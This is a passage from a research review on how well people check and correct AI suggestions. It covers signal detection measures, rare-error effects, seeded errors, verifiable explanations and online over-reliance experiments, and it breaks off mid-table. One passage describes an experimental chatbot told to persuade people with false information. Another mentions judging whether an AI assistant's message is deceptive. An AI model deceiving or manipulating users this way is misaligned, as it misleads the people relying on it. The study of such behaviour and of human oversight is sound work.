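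d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate) = −0.62 + 1.47 = 0.85

c = −[z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)] / 2 = (0.62 + 1.47) / 2 = 1.05

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 7% becomes −1.47. A d′ of zero means the reviewer rejects right and wrong labels equally often. A positive criterion means she is reluctant to reject.

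The table keeps the analyst's d′ at 0.85 and moves only her threshold.

| Criterion | Wrong labels caught (of 150) | Right labels rejected (of 850) | Wrong final decisions (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 285 | 335 |
| 1.05 (the analyst) | 40 | 60 | 170 |
| 2.04 | 8 | 6 | 148 |

All three rows show the same skill. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the bottom row is the best she can do, and there she gets two more decisions right per 1,000 than if she accepted every label. Telling her to be stricter would do harm, and she needs better evidence or more training to improve.

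The best criterion depends on how common errors are and what each mistake costs:

Best c = ln[(right labels × cost of rejecting one) / (wrong labels × cost of accepting one)] / d′

If accepting a wrong label is as bad as rejecting a right one, the reviewer's optimal criterion is ln(850/150)/0.85, or 2.04. If accepting a wrong label is ten times as bad, the optimal criterion falls to −0.67, and she should reject nearly two thirds of all labels. The best criterion therefore depends on how the two errors are weighted, but a higher d′ is an advantage under any weighting.

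Most of the analyst's d′ of 0.85 comes from her having her own answer before she saw the label, which has little to do with checking. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same model to cases where the person and the AI initially disagree. In those cases, the analyst followed correct advice 70% of the time and wrong advice 60% of the time, which gives a d′ of only 0.27.

The formulas also assume that suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for right and wrong labels. They give no finite value when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, as often happens in short tests. A common fix is to replace 100% with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases, so a reviewer who catches all ten of ten errors gets a rate of 95%.

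### When errors are rare

Suppose the manufacturer buys better software that errs in only 2% of cases, and the analyst's d′ and criterion stay the same. Among 1,000 labels, she now catches about 5 of the 20 errors and rejects about 69 of the 980 correct labels, so only 7% of her rejections are justified. The error rate among accepted labels falls from 2% to 1.6%, but 8.4% of final decisions are wrong, over four times as many as without review. At six minutes a label, she spends about 19 hours reviewing for each error she catches.

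The analyst is as good as before. The catch rate and the false rejection rate measure her performance, while the share of justified rejections and the remaining errors also depend on the *base rate*, meaning how often the software is wrong. With her two rates, and with both kinds of mistake equally bad, review reduces the total number of mistakes only if the software errs in more than about 21% of cases. To catch half of the 20 errors without increasing that total, she could reject no more than ten correct labels, which requires a d′ of about 2.3.

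Some AI systems have low error rates. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a study of AI-written clinical summaries in which 1.47% of cases contained hallucinations and 3.45% contained omissions.

A reviewer's behaviour may change as errors become rare. Researchers have studied this mostly in visual search, where people look for a letter, a weapon or a tumour. In a classic experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of displays, and 30% when they appeared in 1%.

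*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons between rare and common targets from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were less willing to report one (their criterion was 1.8 standard deviations higher), but their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from distractors, did not change measurably. The true shift in criterion may be smaller, because the less precise studies tended to find the largest effects.

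If this carries over to AI suggestions, the analyst will become more reluctant to reject labels as the software becomes more accurate. She would then reject fewer correct labels, which is the right response if rejecting a correct label and missing an error are equally harmful. It is dangerous where a single missed error can do great harm.

The shift may be smaller at work. Caruso and colleagues found that it was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, whereas the analyst learns a year later, if at all. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people even became more willing to report the rare category. Searching an X-ray image is also a different task from checking a supplier's accounts.

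### What seeded errors solve and distort

Rare errors also make the catch rate hard to estimate. If the analyst catches 5 of 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval for her catch rate runs from about 11% to 47%. Narrowing it to plus or minus five percentage points would take around 300 errors, which at a 2% error rate means the software would have to label 15,000 suppliers.

Someone must also find the errors the reviewer missed, because rejected labels routinely get a second look but accepted ones usually don't. *To Err Is Human* (2025) evaluates an AI checker for research papers. It measures how many flagged problems were real by reading the flagged problems in 60 papers. That method can't show how many problems the checker missed, so the paper measures this by inserting 90 mistakes into 15 copies of papers and counting how many the checker flagged.

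*Seeded errors* apply this method to people. Airport security has for years used a version called Threat Image Projection, which adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Screeners who spot it learn that it was a test, and those whose monthly score falls too low must retrain. In the supplier case, 100 seeded errors would narrow the interval around a 27% catch rate to roughly 19–36%.

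But seeding errors changes the behavior it is meant to measure, because people search differently when targets are common. Adding 100 wrong labels to the manufacturer's 1,000 raises the share of errors from 2% to 11%. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T among L shapes. The T appeared in a tenth of the real trials. Adding 50 trials with a known T among 250 real ones helped the students find more of the real targets. A later experiment suggests that the extra trials worked because they made targets seem more common, and not through feedback alone.

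An employer may welcome that effect, but it means that a catch rate measured during seeding is probably too high for periods without it.

The benefit was also narrow. When students searched for both Ts and Os but every seeded target was a T, they found more Ts but not more Os. In another experiment, eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the more frequently seeded letter, but did not inspect more shapes overall. An analyst who repeatedly sees seeded mistakes in delivery records may likewise get better at finding those mistakes but not at spotting out-of-date ownership.

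The evidence on false alarms conflicts. They hardly changed in Becker and colleagues' experiments, but they were so rare to begin with that a small rise would have been hard to see. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier project tried seven remedies for missed rare targets. The only one that worked, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also raised false alarms. Seeding test cases is also not always the best use of a reviewer's time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

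Seeded errors may also differ from real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI review tools. The best tool caught 71 and the worst 30. All the tools missed the same seven errors, each an omission that Litvak had created by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak notes that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers. The same problem arises when the reviewers are people. Inserting a wrong figure is easy, but in the clinical summaries above, omissions were more than twice as common as hallucinations.

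A useful report on seeded errors would give the catch rate for each type of error and the number of errors the organisation planted. It would also give the false rejection rate on ordinary suggestions, since a reviewer who expects planted errors may start rejecting everything. Someone has to remove the planted errors before anyone acts on them.

### Making answers cheaper to check

An analyst's sensitivity depends partly on what she can find out in the time she has. Fok and Weld argue that an AI's explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. They compare good explanations, such as a path drawn through a maze, to certificates in computer science, which let anyone quickly check a solution that may have taken exponentially long to find.

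Most explanations do not let users check an AI's answer quickly. Fok and Weld contrast two explanations that both highlight a passage of text. In the first, an AI answers "Ulm" when asked where Albert Einstein was born and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that says so. The user can verify the answer by reading that sentence. In the second, an AI answers "positive" when asked whether a film review is positive and highlights some praise for the special effects. The review ends by calling the film terrible, but the user has to read all of it to find that out.

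Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only when they let people verify the AI's answer, and they support this with 29 results from published experiments. In all five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no such gain, and in the remaining three the gain also appeared without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were published, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been.

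*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023) provides more direct support. Live programming shows the values a program produces while the programmer is editing it, which makes it easier to check AI-written code by running it. All six participants who failed to judge the code correctly were in the group without live programming. Some accepted wrong code, and others doubted correct code.

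Fok and Weld concede several limits. An AI can give a believable reason for a wrong answer, as with the film review. It can also give a bad reason for a right answer, so that the person either rejects the answer or has to solve the problem from scratch. And no explanation can verify in advance an answer that depends on chance, as with the two identical loan applications. This last limit matters in the supplier case because even an insolvency notice only makes a missed delivery more likely.

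Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reject the central claim. They argue that verifiability matters only to the extent that an explanation directly reveals the true answer, and that explanations can also help by changing how people use other information. For example, a note that the software often mislabels renamed firms doesn't verify any particular label, but it could prompt the analyst to open the right files.

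A reanalysis of Lai and Tan's experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews found that highlighting the words that most influenced the AI's prediction raised people's accuracy by ten percentage points, while highlighting random words raised it by seven. Fok and Weld list the same study among the failures because people with explanations did not outperform the AI. The disagreement is partly about which metric to use. The reanalysis measures whether explanations improve people's decisions at all, while Fok and Weld measure whether the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

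Fok and Weld point out that when an AI is more accurate than people, anything that makes people follow it more will raise accuracy. The seven-point gain from random highlights, which cannot help people verify anything, may therefore not be a problem for their account. Signal detection measures could help settle such cases. An explanation that makes checking easier should raise d′, while one that only persuades should raise the criterion, so that people reject fewer answers, both right and wrong.

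### Evidence that a check took place

Measuring a catch rate, the share of wrong suggestions that reviewers catch, requires many cases with known answers. Process measures describe what a reviewer did in a single case, and an organisation can collect them on the day of the review. The most informative process measure is whether the reviewer obtained *diagnostic evidence*, meaning evidence that would probably look different if the suggestion were wrong. If the software labels a company "safe", the company's current accounts are diagnostic, but a list of factors that the software supplies with every label may not be.

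*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) counts a person as having checked an AI's answer if they examined the evidence, even if they reached the wrong conclusion. Copying a correct answer from the AI doesn't count. The paper also proposes a type of question that people can't answer by copying. Suppose the claim is that a drink helps adults who don't exercise, and the only trial used trained athletes. A reviewer can repeat the AI's correct verdict that the evidence is insufficient, but must also pick which change to the trial would alter that verdict, such as running it with adults who don't exercise. An analyst could similarly say which fact in the file would turn a "safe" label into a "risky" one.

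Recording which sources people open is easier, but it is weaker evidence of validation. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on factual claims, with two evidence documents one click away. Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim they assessed, and only three people never opened any. When the AI's verdict was wrong, participants still used it 35.7% of the time. Written explanations also seemed to replace some of the reading. Of the people who got them, 55% or 57% opened everything, depending on the type of explanation, compared with 83% of those who got none.

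That rate of opening sources is high for this research. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, where the sources were links to outside pages, people clicked in only 10% to 28% of cases. Chat records often lack data on whether people opened sources. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, notes that exported chats do not record clicks on sources, and that a link lets a reader inspect a source but does not establish that the source supports the claim.

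*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) recommends logging searches and opened sources but treating access and reading time as separate from comprehension. It also warns against treating these records as proof of causation. An analyst who already distrusts a label may be more likely to open the file and to reject the label, so reading and rejection would be correlated in the records even if she learned nothing from the file.

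Organisations can also ask reviewers for written reasons. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students justified accepting or rejecting flawed AI suggestions about their writing. Those who accepted them mostly gave vague approval such as "it's reasonable". One suggestion contained a factual error, but only 14 of the responses rejecting it mentioned that error. Some students who didn't mention it may still have checked carefully, but a correct rejection alone is poor evidence that the reviewer found the fault.

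Process records are better at showing that no check happened than at showing that one did. An analyst who never opened the file did not check the label against it, but one who opened it may not have read it closely.

### How an assumed correction rate changes the answer

When nobody has measured how well reviewers check, planners have to assume a figure. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) shows how much can depend on that assumption. SNAP is the US programme that helps low-income households buy food. From October 2027, states that overpay or underpay by 6% or more of total benefits must cover part of the cost, and some states' share could exceed a billion dollars a year.

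Chohlas-Wood used federal audit records to simulate extra checks before payments go out. In one version, reviewers search for errors in cases selected using a statistical risk score. In another, an AI reads each case file and flags specific discrepancies for reviewers. A third combines the two. The simulation didn't use a real AI, but assumed one that flags 80% of the errors visible in the documents, with 80% of its flags being real errors. It also assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they see flagged and take five minutes per flag. In an ordinary search, they spend ten minutes on each part of a case and have a 50% chance of correcting the errors there.

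On these assumptions, the combined approach brings 26 of the 27 jurisdictions that were at or above the 6% line below it, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for AI flags alone. Where both the combination and risk scores alone reach the target, risk scores alone typically require about seven times as much review work.

Chohlas-Wood then varied the share of flagged errors that reviewers correct and kept the AI the same. The AI flags 80 of every 100 visible errors. Reviewers fix 64 errors if they correct 80% of the flagged ones, and 48 if they correct 60%.

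| Share of real flagged errors that reviewers correct | Below 6% with AI flags alone | Below 6% with the combined approach |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 of 27 | 24 of 27 |
| 80% | 19 of 27 | 26 of 27 |
| 100% | 21 of 27 | 27 of 27 |

Risk scores alone cost seven times as much as the combined approach if reviewers succeed in 50% of ordinary searches, but 2.8 times as much if they succeed in 80% and 2.5 times as much at 90%. At either higher rate, both approaches get all 27 jurisdictions below the threshold. The combined approach stays cheaper in most places, but more than half of its sevenfold advantage came from assuming that people are much better at confirming a flagged error than at finding one themselves. Halving the length of an ordinary check also cuts the ratio from 7 to 3.5, while doubling it raises the ratio to 14.

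The simulation always assumes that false flags, which take reviewers five minutes each, never lead them to change a correct payment. The AI's suggestion here is "there is an error", so a false flag is a wrong suggestion, and the assumption amounts to a catch rate of 100%. The correction rate that Chohlas-Wood varies covers only how reviewers respond to correct suggestions. If they accepted half of the 20 false flags in every 100 flags, they would introduce ten new errors while fixing 64. Chohlas-Wood recommends pilots that measure how accurately and quickly reviewers resolve flags in their normal work. These pilots would have to count wrongly accepted flags as well as missed corrections.

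## Online experiments on following AI advice

Reliance metrics require many decisions with known correct answers, and online experiments are a cheap way to collect them. The participants are mostly crowd workers, people who do short paid tasks through websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Researchers give them a task and advice that is sometimes wrong, and randomly assign them to different versions of the interface. Because the assignment is random, the interface is the likely cause if the groups' behavior differs by more than chance would explain.

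### How a typical experiment works

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations help people and an AI make better decisions together. Each of the 1,626 participants worked on one of three tasks. In two of the tasks, people judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were mostly positive or negative, after labelling at least four of six practice reviews correctly. They saw the AI's recommendation from the start, with a confidence score such as 62.7%, and learned after each answer whether they had been right.

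Participants earned five cents for every correct answer, plus a bonus of 50 cents for getting more than 90% right or a dollar for more than 95%. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, so nobody could earn a bonus by copying it. On average, participants spent 13 minutes and earned $3.35. The third task used 20 questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. People working alone had scored 67% on these questions in a pilot, and the AI scored 65%.

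Bansal and colleagues chose the questions so that the AI would be about as accurate as people. In earlier studies where explanations appeared to improve decisions, the AI had been much more accurate than the people it advised. In one, people alone classified 51% of hotel reviews correctly as genuine or fake, people with the AI 75%, and the AI alone 87%. An explanation can look useful in such a study merely because it makes people copy the AI more often.

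### Explanations, forcing and the cost of checking

People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence classified 89% of beer reviews correctly, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. People who also saw highlights of the words that had most influenced the AI got 88% right. Explanations did not measurably improve accuracy over showing confidence on any of the three tasks, even when one of the researchers wrote them by hand.

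Explaining the AI's answer made people more likely to accept it. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. But on book reviews, they raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easy to spot, so participants learned to be wary of it.

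Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people rarely study each explanation an AI gives and instead form a general impression of whether it is competent. They tested *cognitive forcing*, interface designs that make people think before they accept advice. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replaced it with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

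Some versions showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The three forcing versions made participants answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The table gives the results for picking the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
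| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than people who had no AI. It also raised overall accuracy by only one point. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, and accuracy on those questions rose 19 points, which by itself would have added nearly five points overall. The published averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on questions where the AI was right. This estimate is rough because the averages are rounded and statistically adjusted, but forcing probably made people reject more good advice as well as more bad advice.

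Participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. Cognitive forcing seemed to help people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others. When the AI was wrong, the share of these people who correctly chose both the ingredient to remove and its replacement rose from 2% to 11%. Among other participants, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Both groups improved by a similar amount at choosing the ingredient to remove.

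Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued instead that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain by getting it right. In five experiments, 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. They had little effect when checking took about as much effort with them as without them. This fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification, which could also explain why highlighted words failed in the review tasks.

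*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while results were better in content-creation tasks. Combinations tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better than people. The supplier analyst, who scored 83% with software that scored 85% alone, is an example of the harmful case.

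### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

Bansal and colleagues thought that explanations had failed to help because they led people to over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues checked this by reanalysing the LSAT data with the framework that separates how often people follow an AI from whether they follow it in the right cases. People did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. None of the explanations measurably reduced either kind of loss.

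A general warning that the AI makes mistakes would therefore have helped participants recover only a small part of what they lost. They needed help recognising which questions the AI was likely to get wrong.

The size of the discrimination loss is less certain than its direction. The main analysis uses the upper-bound benchmark, which treats the AI's seven errors in 20 questions as predictable and so overstates the loss.

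Guo and colleagues also reanalysed Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfect decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the participants' own answers, so no interface could have produced much complementarity. Telling participants how accurate the AI was worked better than highlighting words. People in both groups lost about the same amount by following the AI too often or too seldom, so the advantage came from better discrimination. This is a little surprising, since the accuracy figure was the same for every review and participants could not use it alone to identify the reviews on which to doubt the AI.

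### Advice that is nearly always wrong

In most of these experiments, participants had to choose an answer. At work, people can often say that they don't know. For example, an analyst might mark a supplier as "unclear" and ask for more documents. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice affects how people use this option. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that rarely appear in online text and used a language model that answered the questions wrong almost every time.

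The table shows the share of questions that participants declined to answer. In the rows marked "paid", they gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: advice on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: advice on request, repeated with prepared answers | 44% | 3% |
| 2: advice on request, unpaid | 17% | 1% |
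| 2: advice on request, paid | 21% | 2% |
| 3: advice on request, unpaid | 32% | 2% |
| 3: advice on request, paid | 41% | 8% |
| 4: advice shown automatically, unpaid | 35% | 1% |
| 4: advice shown automatically, paid | 39% | 7% |

Access to the AI nearly ended people's willingness to say "I don't know", whether they asked for the advice or not. Without payment for accuracy, people with the AI got 9.2% of questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Some people with the AI must therefore have given up answers they would have got right alone. Average confidence, measured only in the second experiment, was 76 out of 100 with the AI and 30 without it.

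Payment helped a little in the second experiment. Paid participants asked for advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 without payment, and accuracy with the AI rose from 10% to 17%. But under the payment rule, paid participants with the AI still lost about six cents per question on average, compared with about one cent for those without it, although they could have avoided any loss by declining every question.

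Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants' behaviour can't be sensible delegation, because the AI was unreliable. That is true if we judge people by outcome, but their behaviour looks more reasonable given what they could have known, since many had probably used chatbots that are usually right. Newer models the researchers tried often answered most of the same questions correctly, and the hardest question was the only one they all got wrong. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right, though if they do, it would often be an improvement.

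Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments to test whether people learn to ignore a bad adviser after seeing it fail several times. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with a chatbot before giving a final answer. On the first four, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. The table shows how often participants then switched to the chatbot's answer.

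| Experiment | Told the right answer after each question? | Chatbot always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (conversations only) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (conversations only) | No | 38% | – | 48% |

Participants who learned the right answers came to rely less on the chatbot that had been wrong. Those who didn't learn them followed it about as often as the chatbot that had always been right. The percentages are lower in the third experiment because the participant had answered the last question correctly and very confidently. All 420 participants in that experiment were also students, and the researchers randomly assigned who got feedback, so a difference between groups of students cannot easily explain the result.

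Participants without feedback had some awareness of the errors. In the second experiment, they rated the chatbot that had always been wrong as making more mistakes than the one that had always been right (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally often. This is another case where what people said about an AI didn't match how they used it.

The supplier analyst resembles the participants without feedback, because she does not learn whether a label was right until a year later. Four wrong labels in a row might therefore not change how she treats the fifth. Seeded errors that she learns about immediately could give her some of that feedback.

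However, the chatbot in these experiments was unusually forceful, because Jones and colleagues had instructed it to persuade people as effectively as possible, with false information if necessary. In the third experiment, some participants got only a one-line hint with no argument, and 17% of them switched answers on the last question, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. A label such as "risky" is closer to the hint than to a conversation. The fourth experiment, with crowd workers, compared the chatbot with human advisers who had the same instructions. Across all questions, people ended up with the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and the human advisers' answer 65% of the time.

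### Skewed predictions and badly stated confidence

Real tools are seldom wrong every time, but their errors may lean in one direction. This can happen because of *class imbalance*, where some outcomes are over-represented in the training data. For example, if the manufacturer trained its software on records from a recession, the software might label too many suppliers "risky" in a normal year.

A person could correct for this by remembering that few suppliers miss major deliveries. But people often give too little weight to how common something is, which is called *base-rate neglect*. For example, most women who test positive in breast cancer screening do not have the disease, because it is rare, but even doctors often greatly overestimate the chance that such a woman has it.

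von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, tested what happens when the two problems meet. In their experiment, 46 people judged from a list of symptoms whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Each participant used one AI trained on balanced data and another trained on data with too many dengue cases. They answered first and could then revise.

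The imbalance made it harder for participants to follow the AI when it was right and ignore it when it was wrong. It also reinforced their base-rate neglect, whereas the balanced version helped them rely on the AI more appropriately over time. This is plausible, because noticing that an AI diagnoses dengue too often requires knowing that dengue is rare. But the sample of 46 people was small, and von Felten and colleagues decided to analyse changes over time only after registering their plan, so the finding about improvement needs to be replicated.

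An accurate AI can also report too much or too little confidence. An AI is *well calibrated* if, for example, 70% of the cases to which it gives a 70% probability turn out positive. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices estimated the probability that a white blood cell was a blast, an immature cell that can indicate cancer. They practised with an AI that was 94% accurate and then judged 120 new images without it.

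One group had seen the AI's original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. Another had seen corrected probabilities, mostly close to 0% or 100%. A third had seen only the predicted category. Participants in all three groups started out overconfident. Only those who had seen the original probabilities became better calibrated, with their calibration error falling from about 0.06 to 0.04, where zero is perfect. Every group's accuracy in classifying cells rose by about three or four percentage points.

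The participants seem to have learned mainly to be less certain in general. The experiment measured their judgement after the AI was removed, so it does not show which display would lead people to follow the right suggestions while they are using the AI. The results do suggest that the probabilities that best describe the AI's accuracy may be poor for teaching an analyst who has to judge some cases alone.

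### Which interface features helped

Raees and Papangelis classified the features in the 22 studies they reviewed by their effect on appropriate reliance. Cognitive forcing and second opinions helped. Displaying the AI's uncertainty made no difference, nor did explanations that list the factors behind a prediction or show similar examples. Each classification rests on one to three studies, and some conflict with the results of other experiments.

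In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) compared six features, such as explanations and confidence scores, in one experiment. The 108 participants answered 20 questions about planning meals for people with diabetes. They answered each question alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and then with one of the features added.

In the published counts, participants as a group showed no sign of telling good AI suggestions from bad ones. When only the AI was right, they switched to its answer in 200 of 481 cases, a RAIR of 42%. When only the participant was right, they kept their answer in 109 of 203 cases, an RSR of 54%. The two rates add up to about 95%, while random switching would give about 100%.

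The results suggest that explanations help when they make an answer easier to check and otherwise mainly persuade people to accept it. The maze experiments support the first claim, and the review experiments support the second. Chen and colleagues add little evidence on this point because their abstract and results conflict. They credit text explanations with better decisions in the abstract, but in the results they report a significant gain for visual explanations and none for text.

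Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance but did not improve overall accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested questions from the AI that prompted people to reflect, and these did not significantly improve accuracy either. Forcing therefore seems better suited to decisions where accepting a wrong suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a right one. In the supplier case, that would mean using it only for "safe" labels on critical parts.

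**Displayed uncertainty.** Chen and colleagues found that accuracy rose when people saw confidence scores, which conflicts with the null result in the review. Their evidence is weak because there were 18 people per feature and everyone was seeing each question for the third time. Buçinca and colleagues found no difference between explanations with and without a note that the AI was unsure. The experiment by Bansal and colleagues can't isolate the effect of showing confidence, because everyone who had the AI also saw its confidence.

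Their data do show that confidence scores can be useful. When they split the 50 reviews in half by the AI's confidence, seven of its eight mistakes fell in the less confident half, so a person who checked only those 25 reviews could have caught nearly all the errors. The researchers tried to encourage such checking by showing arguments for both answers whenever confidence was low. This could help only if people who doubted the AI's suggestion could then work out the right answer. People agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, but they did not become more accurate overall.

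Raees and Papangelis list two studies in which a second opinion improved reliance, and they note that it may matter whether people ask for one. Two studies are too few to build a review process on. A second opinion from a similar AI would be less useful if both AIs tend to make the same mistakes.

**Incentives.** Paying for accuracy raised the share of right answers by five to seven percentage points among people with AI access in the film experiments. In the maze experiments, larger rewards also reduced over-reliance. As an everyday example, Raees and Papangelis say that people check an AI's draft of an email to their boss more carefully than its judgment of a tweet's mood. But incentives can't give people knowledge they lack, and even participants paid for accuracy in the film experiments did worse with the AI than without it.

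In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback on the right answers had a larger effect than any of these features, lowering the success of a consistently wrong chatbot from 48% to 21%. It is also the hardest to provide at work, where the right answer may not be known for months, if ever.

### Novices, planted errors and small bonuses

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven simulated the AI. Half of the studies listed the use of laypeople or of tasks unrelated to participants' expertise as a limitation. The studies averaged 309 participants, so sample size is usually not the main weakness. A crowd worker new to a task knows little that would help them catch the AI's mistakes and is not used to working with it.

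Simulating an AI lets researchers decide when it fails, but the simulated errors may be easier or harder to notice than real ones. In the meal experiment, every error was an ingredient the AI failed to recognise. The screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the picture could find the mistake. Making people wait thirty seconds may help them catch such an error, but it would not help an analyst whose file contains no sign that the label is wrong.

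Error rates in these experiments are also high. The AI was wrong on 16% of the reviews, 22.5% of the diabetes questions, 25% of the meals and 35% of the LSAT questions. The rates are high mostly for practical reasons. The review experiments included eight wrong recommendations among 50. With software that errs 2% of the time, getting eight errors would have required 400 reviews, which would take each person almost two hours at 17 seconds per review.

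High error rates probably make participants more suspicious than users of a good tool would be, at least when participants learn the right answers. In visual search, people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare (see the previous section). If the same happens with advice, these experiments underestimate how often people accept an error from software that is nearly always right. The experiments may also make a feature look more useful than it would be at work. A 30-second wait on every case may be worthwhile if it prevents one mistake in 25 cases, but if it prevents one in 300, users wait two and a half hours for each mistake prevented.

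The stakes are low as well. A mistake costs a participant five or ten cents, while an analyst may lose a production line or her reputation. Since payments of this size already made people somewhat more careful, larger consequences might make them more careful still. But crowd workers don't have a queue of forty more labels or a manager who counts completed reviews, and those pressures make people less careful. The online experiments can't show which effect is larger.

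The experiments also leave out questions about life choices, creative work and ethics because they require questions with known answers. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that over-reliance in these areas is harder to detect and may matter more.

Most of the 22 reviewed studies asked participants to answer before seeing the AI's advice. Answering first was also one of the three forcing designs in the meal experiment, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three. The usual way of measuring over-reliance may therefore reduce it, and people may over-rely more on a workplace tool that shows its suggestion immediately than these studies indicate.

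In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction together with the case, and others made their own prediction before seeing it. The two groups did not clearly differ in accuracy. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that people who answered first lost less by following the AI too often or too rarely, but slightly more by following it in the wrong cases. Answering first seems to have changed how much people relied on the AI without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

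## Experiments on checking AI output for errors

In the experiments so far, people had a question to answer and an AI suggestion to help them. Many workplace tools instead produce finished work, such as a program or a table of figures, which a person has to check for errors. Researchers can study this by giving people output with known errors and counting how many they catch.

### AI help and the errors people correct

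Shi and colleagues studied whether people can still correct AI systems that are about as accurate as people. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 crowd workers on 3,957 items. For some items, workers judged whether an AI assistant's last message in a conversation was deceptive. For others, they decided whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it. The rest were factual questions, reasoning puzzles and pairs of chatbot replies to choose between. Three workers judged each item without help, three with one kind of AI help and three with another. Each group's most common answer counted as the human answer.

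Without help, people got 62.5% of items right and the model Claude Sonnet got 65.3%, but they often got different items right. Shi and colleagues describe this with two measures. *Opportunity*, the share of items that people got right and the AI got wrong, was 12.7%. Using the human answer on these items would fix an error. *Risk*, the share that the AI got right and people got wrong, was 15.5%, and using the human answer on these would introduce an error. Someone who always knew whose answer to use would score 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%, missing only the 22% of items that both got wrong.

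In the first kind of help, Sonnet listed up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the second, the model Gemini split the item into smaller questions, filled in the answers it gave consistently and left the rest to the rater. The table shows how accurate people were. The whole-number percentages are derived from the published figures.

| | All items | Items the AI got right | Items the AI got wrong |
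|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% |
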